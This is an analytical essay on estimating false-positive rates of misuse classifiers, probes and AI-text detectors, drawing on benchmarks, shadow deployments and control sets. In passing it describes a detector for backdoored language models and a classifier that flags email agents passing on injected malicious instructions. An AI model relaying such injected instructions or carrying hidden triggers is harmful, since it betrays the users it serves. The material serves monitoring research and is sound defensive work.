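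*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports several false-positive rates for classifiers that detect requests for help with cyberattacks among the inputs to Google's model Gemini. Some of the classifiers are language models instructed to judge each input, and others are probes that read Gemini's internal activity.

They tested every classifier on four kinds of harmless input:

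- 33,132 ordinary short prompts, all about coding and partly from random user traffic
- security questions that serve as hard negatives, such as how a famous data breach happened (cybersecurity experts selected and labelled these)
- synthetic conversations of several turns that discuss security but never become malicious
- 812 very long inputs, with an average length of more than 900,000 tokens, the fragments of words that a language model processes

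The table shows the FPRs of five of the sixteen classifiers.

| Classifier | Ordinary short prompts | Hard negatives | Multi-turn hard negatives | Very long inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.3% | 14.09% | 19.67% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 0.2% | 6.71% | 13.11% | 0.2% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 10.07% | 3.28% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.3% | 4.70% | 3.28% | 7.76% |
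| MultiMax probe with 20 heads | 1.12% | 6.04% | 9.84% | 82.14% |

Three of these classifiers have the same FPR on ordinary prompts, so nobody could have predicted from that rate that one of them would have by far the highest FPR on very long inputs and another would have by far the highest on security questions.

Here the curated set gives the higher rate, the reverse of the Dolly result. A developer who tested the prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash only on hard negatives would put its FPR at 14%, about 47 times its rate on ordinary prompts. A service's overall FPR depends on its users. If 1% of the harmless inputs were like the hard negatives and the rest were ordinary short prompts, it would be 0.44%. At a security company where half the harmless inputs were like the hard negatives, it would be 7.2%.

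The rates on hard negatives are also imprecise, although they are published to two decimal places. Nearly all of them are whole multiples of 1/149 for single prompts and 1/61 for conversations, so the two sets probably contain 149 and 61 examples. With 149 examples, a rate of 14.09% is 21 prompts, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 21%.

The ordinary prompts are far more numerous, but random user traffic may contain a few real attacks, and a correct flag on one would count as a false positive. A rate of 0.3% is about 100 flags, so even ten real attacks among them would noticeably inflate the rate.

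### Why length alone can raise the rate

Kramár and colleagues built the very long inputs by lengthening real coding requests from the ordinary short prompts. They had Gemini recall public code repositories on related subjects, then attached this code before or after each request until the whole input was close to the maximum length that Gemini accepts. Because the requests in both sets come from the same source, the sets differ almost only in length. Long inputs in real traffic, such as contracts or server logs, might produce different rates.

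A probe computes a value for every token and combines these values into one score. If it averages them, a harmless input tends to keep a low score at any length, but a short attack inside a long input has little effect on the score. The attention probe, which uses a weighted average, flagged none of the long harmless inputs but missed 88% of the long attacks.

A probe can instead take the maximum over all the tokens, so that a single suspicious passage is enough to raise the score. But adding text can never lower a maximum, and every additional token is another chance to exceed the threshold. If each token of a harmless input has an independent probability p of exceeding it, then an input of n tokens has

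FPR(n) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The same arithmetic makes an agent's FPR per task higher than its FPR per item. Suppose ordinary prompts are 1,000 tokens long and their FPR is 1.12%, as for the last probe in the table. Then p is about 1 in 89,000. At 900,000 tokens, the formula gives an FPR above 99.99%.

The measured rate of 82.14% is lower, probably in part because neighbouring tokens tend to have similar values, so a long text has fewer independent chances of a false positive than it has tokens. Even so, an input with about 150 times as many independent chances as an ordinary prompt is enough to raise the FPR from 1.12% to 82%.

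Another weakness of the MultiMax probes is that unrelated fragments of a long input can add up to a high score. Each probe consists of several "heads", which respond to different patterns, and it adds together the highest value from each head. These values can come from passages hundreds of pages apart.

More heads should make this worse, and the probe with 20 heads did have a much higher FPR on long inputs (82%) than the one with fewer (8%). However, Kramár and colleagues found that results for this type of probe varied greatly with the random seed used in training, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

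Another of their probes largely solved the problem. It takes a weighted average of the values in every run of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest average, so a single stray token has less influence. Its FPR was 0.7% on ordinary prompts and 1.23% on very long inputs, even though its training data contained no long inputs.

If one harmless input in 50 were this long, and the rest were like the ordinary short prompts, the FPR of the 20-head probe would rise from 1.1% to 2.7%, and the long inputs would account for 60% of the false positives. The researchers chose the probe's threshold using validation data that contained no long inputs, so they had no warning of this increase.

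### New tasks for an old threshold

A change in what people ask for can make a threshold unsuitable even when the classifier still ranks inputs well. In *SpecGuard*, Wen, Salem and colleagues (2026) tested a detector of hidden malicious behaviour in language models. Its score is the share of a small model's proposed words that a large model accepts, and an unusually low score is suspicious. On harmless inputs, the average score was about 0.83 for mathematics problems but only 0.68 for summaries, so a threshold that suits mathematics would flag too many harmless summaries. The detector still ranked inputs well within each kind of task, with an AUROC of 0.87 for summaries and at least 0.96 for mathematics, programming and chat.

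*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) shows that a much smaller change can be enough to make a benchmark rate miss the real one. Its classifier, DonkeyRail, checks the replies of AI agents that handle email. It flags replies that closely match emails the agent has read, because copying can be a sign that the agent is passing on a malicious instruction. But people also have good reasons to ask for copied text, such as a quotation or a standard letter.

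Xiao had two language models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, write legitimate replies to four kinds of request: to acknowledge a message, quote an email, paraphrase one, or reuse one as a template. For each model, Xiao used 192 replies to set the threshold and another 192 to test it. The test used the same four tasks in equal numbers, but the requests were worded differently and the emails had a new format.

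Xiao set the threshold so that DonkeyRail would flag at most three of the first 192 replies, and it flagged none for either model. Among the test replies, it flagged 15 of Luna's (7.81%) and 69 of Sol's (35.94%). In an earlier experiment, where the two sets of requests used the same wording, the threshold had produced no false positives on the test replies. Xiao changed the wording and the email format together, so the results cannot show which caused the increase.

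Zero flags out of 192 is also weaker evidence than it seems, because each set of replies came from only 24 request templates. If the 192 replies were independent, zero flags would make an FPR above about 1.6% implausible. But if replies to the same template tend to get the same result, there are effectively only 24 observations, and the limit rises to about 12%. An unlucky choice of templates could then partly explain Luna's 7.81%, but not Sol's 35.94%.

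Switching from one model to the other also changes the population the classifier is applied to. Sol followed instructions more faithfully than Luna, reproducing the requested email in full in 47 of 48 quotation tasks, compared with 22 for Luna. DonkeyRail checks for exact copying, so an operator who replaced Luna with Sol would see more false positives even if the classifier and the users' requests stayed the same.

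The gap between benchmark and new inputs was even wider at the default threshold of 0.5, where DonkeyRail flagged 1.9% of the negatives in its own test data but 36% of Luna's legitimate replies and 51% of Sol's. The rates for Luna and Sol are not estimates of the FPR in a real mailbox, because Xiao wrote the emails and requests and made half of the tasks involve heavy copying. DonkeyRail flagged all of Sol's replies to the heavy-copying tasks and 2% of Sol's other replies. If 5% of the replies in a mailbox involved heavy copying, these two rates would give an overall FPR of about 7%.

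## What the share of flagged traffic reveals

Every rate in those experiments depends on a chosen collection of harmless inputs. An operator with live traffic can instead run the classifier on whatever users send and count the flags, which requires no labels. Converting that count to an FPR requires an assumption about how many of the inputs are truly positive, and that assumption gets harder to defend as classifiers improve.

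### Shadow deployment

In a shadow deployment, the classifier scores live inputs but the service does not act on the scores, so users notice nothing. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same arrangement for software that manages communications networks. The new software proposes actions, the existing controller does not act on them, and the operator records what would have happened. This continues until the results are stable across different traffic conditions.

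A filter that already blocks messages can distort its own flag rate. When it blocks a harmless question, the user may rephrase it four times, producing five flags in total, or may give up and send nothing more. Shadow deployment, in which the filter records flags but blocks nothing, avoids both problems.

The share of flagged traffic can also expose a recurring mistake before it affects anyone. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a monitor that checks an AI agent's output for fabricated content, partly by looking for repeated boilerplate. On its first production run, it flagged a star-rating field that about ten sources repeated legitimately, an error that would have recurred daily. The developers fixed the rule that day, and the monitor then raised no flags for 26 days. If days are independent, that record is still consistent with false alarms on up to 11% of days. Because a monitor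 that couldn't detect anything would also raise no flags, the developers re-ran their offline detection tests, and the monitor passed all six.

### From a flag rate to a range for the FPR

Developers often treat the flag rate on live traffic as the false-positive rate, assuming that almost none of the traffic is truly positive. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, call misuse "a rare event in the real world", which is surely right for most services. But positives must also be rare compared with flags, which are themselves rare if the classifier is good.

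Solving the flag-rate identity for the FPR gives

FPR = (flag rate − prevalence × TPR) / (1 − prevalence)

The TPR on live traffic is usually unknown, but it must lie between 0 and 1. Putting in 1 gives the lowest possible FPR and putting in 0 gives the highest:

(flag rate − prevalence) / (1 − prevalence) ≤ FPR ≤ flag rate / (1 − prevalence)

If the left-hand side is negative, the lower limit is zero. The flag rate is a weighted average of the TPR and the FPR, so if the TPR is at least as high as the FPR, the FPR cannot exceed the flag rate. This tightens the upper limit slightly.

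The table applies these formulas to a classifier that flags 0.05% of traffic.

| Prevalence | Lowest possible FPR | FPR if the TPR is 95% | Highest possible FPR | Precision if the TPR is 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.049% | 0.049% | 0.050% | 2% |
| 0.01% | 0.040% | 0.041% | 0.050% | 19% |
| 0.03% | 0.020% | 0.022% | 0.050% | 57% |
| 0.05% | 0% | 0.0025% | 0.050% | 95% |

The same flag rate can correspond to very different false-positive rates, depending on how common positives are. If a classifier has a true-positive rate of 95% and flags 0.05% of inputs, its false-positive rate is about 0.04% when one input in 10,000 is positive, but about 0.0025% when one in 2,000 is. About four flags in five are wrong in the first case, and about one in 20 in the second.

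The gap between the two limits is almost exactly the prevalence. If the flag rate is 0.05%, an operator who wants to estimate the FPR to within a tenth of that rate therefore needs to know that prevalence is below 0.005%, or one input in 20,000. To show this by labelling random inputs, the operator would have to label about 60,000 and find no positives. The upper limit is much easier to establish because it barely changes while prevalence is low, and for many purposes it is enough to know that the FPR is no more than 0.05%.

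The premise usually fails for detectors of AI-written text. If 30% of the essays at a university are AI-written and a detector flags 20% of all essays, the false-positive rate could be anything from zero to 20%, even assuming the detector does no worse than chance.

*One Detector Fits All* (2025) gives an example of each situation, using a detector of malicious software packages. A company ran it for 37 days, during which none of the packages it used was part of an attack. Every flag was therefore false, and the flag rate was the FPR. The detector flagged only 46 packages, or 2.9%, although its threshold had been chosen to give an FPR of 10% on an earlier dataset. On PyPI, the public repository of Python packages, the same detector with a stricter threshold produced 2.48 true positives and 2.18 false positives a day, so the flag rate there was about twice the FPR.

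### Anthropic's production figures

The share of traffic a classifier flags is a reliable estimate of its false-positive rate (FPR) only when harmful inputs are much rarer than flags. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, and an improved version with a "false-positive rate" of about 1.74% on the same traffic. Both figures are shares of all traffic, including any harmful requests. Calling them false-positive rates introduced little error, because even if one input in 1,000 had been a real request for help with a weapon, the improved version's FPR would still have been at least 1.64%. At a flag rate of 0.05%, the same prevalence would be compatible with an FPR of zero, since every flagged input could be a real weapons request.

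The better-known figure from Sharma and colleagues is for a filter that covers only chemical weapons. They tested it on 5,000 random conversations from Claude.ai's free and Pro users. The refusal rate was 0.38 percentage points higher with the filter than without it, a difference of 19 conversations. Anthropic wrote in its announcement of the paper that the increase "was not statistically significant".

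The filter may still have had false positives. The chatbot refuses some requests without any filter, and Anthropic put a separate margin of error around each refusal rate. Suppose the chatbot alone refused 100 of 5,000 conversations (2%) and the filtered version refused 119. If these were two independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −0.2 to +1.0 percentage points, which includes zero.

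But the samples were probably not independent. If the researchers applied the filter to the same replies they used for the unfiltered rate, the filter could only add refusals, and 19 additions cannot be chance variation around zero. The interval for the increase would then be about 0.2 to 0.6 points. This interval seems more useful to an operator, who wants to know how large the effect could be. A non-significant result from 5,000 conversations can't rule out an increase of half a point.

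The 0.38 points measure the extra inconvenience to users, so they also leave out harmless conversations that the filter flagged but the chatbot would have refused anyway. The filter's own flag rate may therefore have been higher.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a newer system in a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. The system flagged 0.05% of queries. With a month of traffic, sampling error is probably negligible, so nearly all the uncertainty about the false-positive rate comes from not knowing how many flags were correct.

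Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a post about this work, describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate "on harmless queries", although the figure also includes correct refusals. If anything, this wording makes the classifier look worse than it is, since the flag rate is effectively a ceiling on the FPR.

The post's other comparison, which calls 0.05% an 87% drop from the original system, is weaker. The original figure was an increase of 0.38 percentage points per conversation, for a filter on chemical weapons alone. The newer rate is per query, and the newer system also covers biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The difference in units could account for much of the gap. If a conversation had five queries, each with an independent 0.076% chance of a flag, 0.38% of conversations would have at least one flag. Cunningham and colleagues built their own version of the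 older design, and it refused 0.073% of production traffic when measured per query. The drop from that rate to 0.05% is about a third.

### WildChat against production traffic

The same paper allows a direct comparison between a public dataset and live traffic. The researchers set thresholds on WildChat, the collection of real users' chats, and then recorded refusals in the first week after deployment. In the table below, an exchange classifier is one that reads the chatbot's reply together with the prompt.

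| System | Refusal or flag rate set on WildChat | Production refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 0.1% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 0.1% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 0.1% for the second stage alone | 0.036% |

The flag rate on WildChat was 1.4 times the production rate for the first system and 2.6 times for the second. This may be because WildChat contains a larger share of provocative or borderline requests than Anthropic's customers send, though the published rates can't confirm this. Flag rates also include correctly flagged attacks, so a difference in the frequency of real attacks would contribute to the gap. Tehabsim and colleagues found the opposite problem with Dolly's curated prompts, where thresholds set on the prompts flagged more real chats than expected.

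Two systems with the same rate on WildChat had production rates that differed by a factor of almost two, so no single correction factor would have predicted both. Applying the first system's correction factor to the second would have given an estimate of 0.073%.

The two-stage cascade offers a third comparison, though a less clean one. Its first stage screens all traffic and passes about 10% to the second, which makes the final decision. The researchers set the second stage's threshold to flag 0.1% of WildChat when used by itself. In production, the second stage receives only the queries that the first passes on, so the cascade can refuse no more than the second stage would alone, and possibly much less. Part of the drop from 0.1% to 0.036% may therefore come from the first stage rather than from the change of traffic. Running the whole cascade on WildChat would separate the two effects.

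### Queries, conversations and users

Even at a rate of 0.05% per query, false flags accumulate over a user's queries, as they do over the items in an agent's task. If each harmless query has an independent 0.05% chance of being flagged, the chance of at least one false flag is about 2.5% for 50 queries and 39% for 1,000. A service with a million users who each send 50 harmless queries would produce about 25,000 false flags, spread over nearly as many people.

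False flags are unlikely to be independent, since someone who gets one for asking about pesticides will probably ask about pesticides again. This clustering changes how the false flags are spread across users, but not their total number. However the flags cluster, the share of users with at least one cannot exceed the false-positive rate per query times the number of queries per user, which is 2.5% here. If all 25,000 false flags fell on 5,000 people, only 0.5% of users would be affected, but they would average five refusals each.

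The share of sessions flagged is a poor guide to the share of queries flagged unless the length of sessions is known. When Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests. Although 5% is a hundred times 0.05%, a rate of 0.05% per query could produce nearly the same session figure. If each session had 100 queries, each with an independent 0.05% chance of a flag, 4.9% of sessions would have at least one. With five queries per session, 5% would imply about 1% per query. The Fable 5 safeguards also cover more subjects, and Anthropic said it had tuned them conservatively, so the rate per query probably did rise, but the size of the increase cannot be calculated from the session figure alone.

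Announcements of improvements can mix units. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Anthropic promised 85% fewer interventions on medical or biology questions and, for some users, roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. The second figure could change if people worked in shorter sessions, even if the classifier stayed the same.

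The bounds on the FPR work for any unit, such as users or messages, provided that the flag rate and the prevalence use the same one. Prevalence is normally higher per user than per message, as in OpenAI's estimates for mental health emergencies, so combining a per-user flag rate with a per-message prevalence would make too many flags look false.

### Users whose work resembles the forbidden topic

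The overall false-positive rate (FPR) can be low even when the rate for a small group is very high. If a group sends a share w of the harmless queries, its FPR can be as high as the overall FPR divided by w. With an overall FPR of 0.05%, a group that sends 1% of harmless queries could have an FPR of up to 5%, and one that sends 0.1% could have an FPR of up to 50%.

Suppose chemists send 1% of the harmless queries and receive 80% of the false flags, and that their FPR is 4% while everyone else's is 0.01%. Over 50 independent queries, a chemist has an 87% chance of at least one false flag, compared with 0.5% for other users. Applying the overall FPR of about 0.05% to every user would give 2.5%, which is much too low for chemists and too high for everyone else.

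Measurements on chemistry questions suggest that differences of this size are realistic. Sharma and colleagues ran their chemical weapons filter on 1,000 WildChat queries about chemistry, and it blocked a further 3.4% beyond the 3.6% that the chatbot itself refused. That increase is nine times the increase on general traffic. A language model selected the queries only for being about chemistry, so a few of the blocked ones may have been harmful.

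The filter's false-positive rate was 1.50% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, but 26.05% on those from GPQA, a much harder graduate-level test. Larger classifiers generally had lower rates on these questions, and the researchers concluded that the filter lacked the expertise to tell advanced chemistry from dangerous chemistry. If so, people who ask the most specialised questions will get the most false positives.

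*The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tested probes on 70 harmless requests, each matched with a harmful one on the same topic. With thresholds set on other data, its main probes blocked most of the harmless requests, although they had rarely blocked harmless requests on another benchmark. Even its reference probes blocked between 9 and 18 of the 70. The paper states that such sets do not estimate rates on natural traffic. They come closer to doing so for someone whose traffic consists of such requests.

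Fable 5 is the most extreme case so far. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the model launched with almost all biology queries blocked. Fewer than 5% of sessions were flagged on average across all users, but a biologist could still have found the model unusable for work. In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the classifier, which cut biology-related "fallbacks", where a less capable model answers instead, by about 85% in its tests. That figure covers all flags, both true and false positives. If the classifier still caught as many true positives as before, the whole reduction came from false positives, which must have fallen by at least that percentage.

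That calculation uses Anthropic's definition of a positive, which includes legitimate research in virology, toxicology and molecular design because the same knowledge could help someone build a weapon. When the classifier diverts a virologist's question about a vaccine, Anthropic counts the flag as correct, even though the virologist would consider it a false positive. An FPR under this definition excludes such questions, so it could fall to zero without making the model more useful to that virologist.

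## Real inputs known to be negative without labelling

A flag rate on live traffic gives only a range for the FPR, because some flagged inputs may be true positives. If an operator can find a control set, which is a collection of real inputs that includes no positives, every flag on it is a false positive, and its flag rate is the FPR.

Real inputs are usually known to be negative because they predate what the classifier is meant to detect. ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022, so it cannot have written an essay from 2019, and nobody spread false claims about COVID-19 in 2018. An operator can also learn afterwards that a period contained no positives, as one company did after scanning its software packages for 37 days without an attack. Filters against chatbot misuse have no such cutoff date, because people could ask a chatbot dangerous questions from the day it was released. Most of the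 evidence therefore concerns detectors of AI-written text.

Nobody has to label a control set by hand, so it can be very large, and researchers can measure the FPR separately for many kinds of input. If it comes from the same source as the live inputs, it also includes the unusual and messy inputs that benchmarks tend to leave out.

### Web pages from before 2022

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of the web contains AI-generated or AI-edited text. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots that the archive Common Crawl made between January 2019 and August 2026. They used the 30 snapshots from before January 2022, when the GPT-3.5 models came into circulation, as the control set.

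The researchers used two detectors. Open Pangram is a language model that the company Pangram Labs trained on labelled examples of human and AI text. Binoculars needs no labelled examples and measures how predictable a text is to a pair of language models. Both had thresholds set for a nominal FPR of 1% on human-written benchmark text. Their actual FPRs on the control crawls were as follows.

| Control pages | Number | Open Pangram | Binoculars |
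|---|---|---|---|
| All English-only pages | 1,336,683 | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| English-only, .com | 829,996 | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| English-only, .gov | 19,931 | 3.4% | 4.7% |
| English-only, .edu | 15,849 | 2.2% | 4.9% |
| English-only, 500 to 900 characters | 270,147 | 3.7% | 6.9% |
| English-only, 1,800 characters or more | 727,671 | 5.9% | 1.3% |
| Bilingual (English and another language) | about 433,000 | 28.5% | 2.8% |

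Every rate in the table is above 1%. Binoculars has the lower FPR overall, but Open Pangram produces fewer false positives on university and government websites.

Bilingual pages make up a quarter of the English and bilingual control pages but about two thirds of Open Pangram's false positives. Binoculars did not show this problem, so the cause must lie in how Open Pangram works. Open Pangram's false positives clustered by website, which Visokay and colleagues take as a sign that it responds to site templates rather than to what people wrote. Software had removed menus and other boilerplate before the detectors were run, so whatever triggered the flags was still in the cleaned text.

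Some of the flagged pages might have contained machine-written text, since GPT-2 and GPT-3 already existed. To check, the researchers ran Pangram 4, a commercial detector from the same company, on 20,100 random control pages. Open Pangram had flagged 1,593 of these pages. Pangram 4 flagged none of those 1,593 and two of the others.

This is strong evidence, because the two detectors usually agree on AI-written text. On RAID, a benchmark of text from many language models, Pangram 4 missed only 4% of the AI texts that Open Pangram flagged. If even 100 of the 1,593 pages had been AI-written, Pangram 4 should have flagged about 96 of them. The 4% was measured mostly on text from models of around 2023, and Pangram 4 may be worse at recognising GPT-2's output. But few people were publishing GPT-2's output, so nearly all of the 1,593 flags were probably mistakes.

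### From the FPR to the prevalence of AI text

An error of a few percentage points in the FPR matters a great deal to someone estimating how common AI text is. Solving the flag-rate identity for prevalence gives

prevalence = (flag rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, published in 1978, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Subtracting the FPR removes the flags that would occur even if there were no positives, and dividing corrects for positives the test misses.

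Suppose a detector flags 10% of a collection of pages and has a TPR of 72%, which was Open Pangram's rate on RAID. The estimated prevalence depends heavily on the FPR the analyst uses.

| FPR used | Where it comes from | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Benchmark | 12.7% |
| 4.5% | English-only control pages | 8.1% |
| 10.4% | English-only and bilingual control pages together | −0.6% |
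| 28.5% | Bilingual control pages | −42.5% |

If the pages are only in English, using the benchmark FPR makes the estimated share of AI text more than 1.5 times its true value. Around these values, each extra percentage point of FPR lowers the estimate by about 1.3 points. Using an average FPR over both kinds of page is no better, because the estimate falls to zero.

Prevalence cannot be negative, so an estimate like −42.5% shows that the FPR used to calculate it is wrong for these pages. Either the pages differ in kind from those used to measure the FPR, or the FPR has changed.

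Analysts sometimes replace a negative estimate with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this when it applies the correction to an automatic judge of whether two comments by different reviewers are similar. The judge wrongly flagged 3 of 94 pairs in a calibration set, an FPR of 3.2%, and the paper reports zero whenever the judge flags less than 3.2% of pairs. This is reasonable when the estimate is slightly below zero, which could be chance, but it would hide the warning in an estimate far below zero. Three mistakes in 94 are compatible with a true FPR from under 1% to 9%. The paper accounts for this uncertainty by varying both the error rates and the sample when it computes its intervals.

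The correction needs error rates that are unbiased for the specific application, as *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* emphasises. It also fails if the TPR equals the FPR, because the denominator is then zero. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains that if a test is as likely to flag a negative as a positive, its results contain no information about prevalence. Binoculars had a TPR of 34% to 73% on benchmarks, but the statistical model that Visokay and colleagues fitted to the web pages estimated it at only 4.6% for the control period, not much above its FPR.

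A control set does not supply the TPR, so some analysts assume a value. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (Elazar and Antoniak, 2026) applied the correction to arXiv papers. It measured the FPR on papers from 2020 to 2022 and assumed that the detector missed no AI-written papers. In the example above, with an FPR of 4.5%, this assumption would lower the estimate from 8.1% to 5.8%. An estimate made this way is a lower bound on prevalence if the FPR is right.

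### Error rates that vary with the page

Applying the Rogan-Gladen correction separately to each kind of page would give erratic and often negative estimates for the rare kinds. Visokay and colleagues instead used a Bayesian model, which starts with a plausible range for each unknown quantity and narrows those ranges to fit the data.

They sorted pages into cells by language, length, domain ending and centrality, which measures how well connected a website is to other important websites. For each detector, a cell's specificity (one minus its FPR) in the control period is

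log-odds of specificity = base for the language + adjustment for length + adjustment for domain ending + adjustment for centrality

All cells of long pages share one adjustment for length, all .gov cells share one for domain ending, and so on, so the model can estimate an FPR for long, bilingual .gov pages on obscure sites even if the sample contains very few of them. The TPR varies only by detector and by whether the page includes English, because it must be estimated from benchmarks that lack the other categories. The model estimates prevalence in each cell together with these error rates, and poststratification then weights the cells to match the makeup of all eligible pages in the crawl.

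In August 2026, an estimated 23.6% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text, with a 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4%. The researchers did not fix prevalence in the control crawls at zero, which probably pushes this estimate up a little. The fitted model attributes some of Open Pangram's early flags to real AI text and implies that about 1.9% of pages already contained such text in December 2021. This is hard to reconcile with Pangram 4's two flags in 20,100 pages. If Open Pangram's early flags were false positives, the model's FPR is too low, and its later prevalence estimates may be too high.

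A bigger uncertainty is whether the FPR on human-written pages is the same in 2026 as it was in 2021. The share of pages with at least 300 words rose from 49% to 54% over the study period, and Open Pangram has a higher FPR on long pages. The model accounts for this change because length is one of its categories, but it has no category for writers who have picked up phrases from chatbots.

Visokay and colleagues let each error rate shift once, after 2021. They considered it plausible in advance that an FPR of 4.5% could become anything from about 2% to 11%. When they allowed no shift, the estimate for August 2026 rose to 27.7%, but the model fitted the data much worse. When they let the FPR drift gradually, in a trial on part of the data, the estimate fell to between 9% and 22%, depending on how much drift they allowed.

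The data did not favour either the single shift or the gradual drift. A rising flag rate can mean more AI text or more false positives, and the flags alone are not enough to determine which without labels from after 2021. The researchers chose the single shift and state that their final figure depends on it. The interval of 22.9% to 24.4% therefore describes the uncertainty that remains if that choice is right.

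### Social-media comments and retraining on false positives

Dutta, Jaimini and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Scale Social Web Audit of AI Generated Text Detection Systems*, ran detectors on 2019 comments from Reddit and from the YouTube channels of CNN, MSNBC and Fox News. They concentrated on comments longer than 50 tokens because detectors did even worse on shorter ones.

They trained some of the detectors themselves, setting thresholds for an FPR of 1% on the original test data. One was RAIDAR, which has a language model rewrite a text and counts the changes, on the theory that a model changes machine-written text less. Another was Ghostbuster, which uses the probabilities that weaker language models assign to a text's words. On the 2019 comments in the main comparison, RAIDAR's FPR ranged from 8.7% to 17.9%, depending on the source, and Ghostbuster's from 12.5% to 21.4%. RADAR, a ready-made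 detector, flagged between 40% and 73% of the comments.

Dutta and colleagues conclude that detectors are slightly more likely to flag liberal comments than conservative ones, and that they may disadvantage Black and LGBTQ+ users. But the direction of the difference depends on the detector. RADAR flagged 62% of comments in a forum for Democrats and 40% in one for Republicans, while Ghostbuster flagged 13% and 18%. Of the three Reddit forums, BlackPeopleTwitter had the highest FPR for RADAR and Binoculars and the lowest for RAIDAR and Ghostbuster. A platform worried about one group of users would have to measure that group's FPR for the detector it plans to use.

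The researchers also scored comments from 2024, and some results cast doubt on using 2019 comments as a stand-in for later ones. Binoculars flagged roughly 24% of the 2019 comments about LGBTQ+ people and 19% of the 2024 ones, with a similar fall for all three networks. The arrival of AI-written comments should have raised the flag rate. Chance is unlikely to explain all three falls, so either the FPR on human comments fell or Binoculars flags AI-written comments less often than human ones. In both cases, combining the 2019 FPR with an ordinary benchmark TPR would give a negative prevalence estimate for 2024.

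The false positives from a control set are also useful as training data. Yoo and KhudaBukhsh (2023), in *Auditing and Robustifying COVID-19 Misinformation Datasets via Anticontent Sampling*, argue that a classifier trained on a small dataset sees too little of the variety of negatives in the real world, which they call anticontent. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled corpus.
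2. Run it on a large pool of real inputs known to be negative, such as posts from before COVID-19.
3. Add the inputs it flags most confidently to the training data, labelled as negative.
4. Retrain, and repeat until the results are good enough.

Nobody has to label the inputs. Dutta and colleagues report that the method cut the false-positive rate on pre-COVID-19 posts from 14.3% to 0.2%.

That figure probably overstates the benefit for a platform. The hardest negatives for a detector of COVID-19 misinformation are true statements about COVID-19, and no post from 2018 contains one. A classifier could reach an FPR of 0.2% on the old posts by learning to flag only posts that mention the disease, and still flag accurate advice about vaccines. Any control set drawn from before a certain date will lack negatives that only became possible after it.

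Dutta and colleagues applied the method to RAIDAR, adding the more confident half of the false positives in each round. The table shows the share of YouTube comments that RAIDAR flagged before and after retraining.

| Channel | 2019, before | 2019, after | 2024, before | 2024, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 13.85% | 11.00% | 16.74% | 16.65% |
| MSNBC | 16.90% | 15.33% | 17.48% | 16.93% |
| Fox News | 14.80% | 9.26% | 14.34% | 13.57% |

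They call the improvement modest, and judging by the 2024 columns, it may be even smaller. Most comments in 2024 were presumably still written by people, so if retraining had reduced false positives on human comments in general, the 2024 flag rate should have fallen nearly as much as the 2019 rate. It fell by less than one percentage point on every channel, compared with 1.6 to 5.5 points for 2019. Retraining may have fitted the detector to comments from 2019 rather than to human comments more broadly. The margins of error are mostly between one and five points, so this evidence is only suggestive.

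RAIDAR may also have had less to learn from extra examples than the COVID-19 classifiers, because it classifies a text by a few measures of how much a rewrite changes it. If a human comment and an AI-written one score the same on these measures, extra examples can't help the detector distinguish them and can only make it less likely to flag either.

### Low rates on essays and reviews

Commercial detectors have done much better on some control sets. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, studied 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy, each with at least five essays. The 2022 deadline was one day after ChatGPT's release, so they treated the essays from 2020 to 2022 as written without it. The table gives the FPR per essay for two commercial detectors, which label each text as "AI", "mixed" or "human".

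| What counts as a flag | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero: "AI" with high confidence | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| GPTZero: "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 1.4% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| Pangram: "AI" | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pangram: "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4% | 1.6% | 2.8% |

An admissions office that acted only on "AI" labels would wrongly flag very few essays. If it also acted on "mixed" labels, it would wrongly flag at least ten times as many with Pangram. Counting both labels, 11.9% of applicants in 2022 had at least one flagged essay. If false positives were independent and the FPR were 2.8% per essay, 13.2% of applicants with five essays would have at least one, so false positives hardly clustered by applicant, whereas false positives on websites did cluster.

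Isley and colleagues found no evidence of a higher FPR for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test, although earlier research had found detectors to be biased against non-native writers. The programme was competitive and taught in English, so the result may not hold for students who are still learning the language.

The researchers also removed essay prompts, headers and formatting marks before running the detectors. This changed the labels of 1,015 essays across all six years, 865 of them from AI to non-AI. An operator who cleans only the control set or only the live inputs will therefore measure the wrong FPR.

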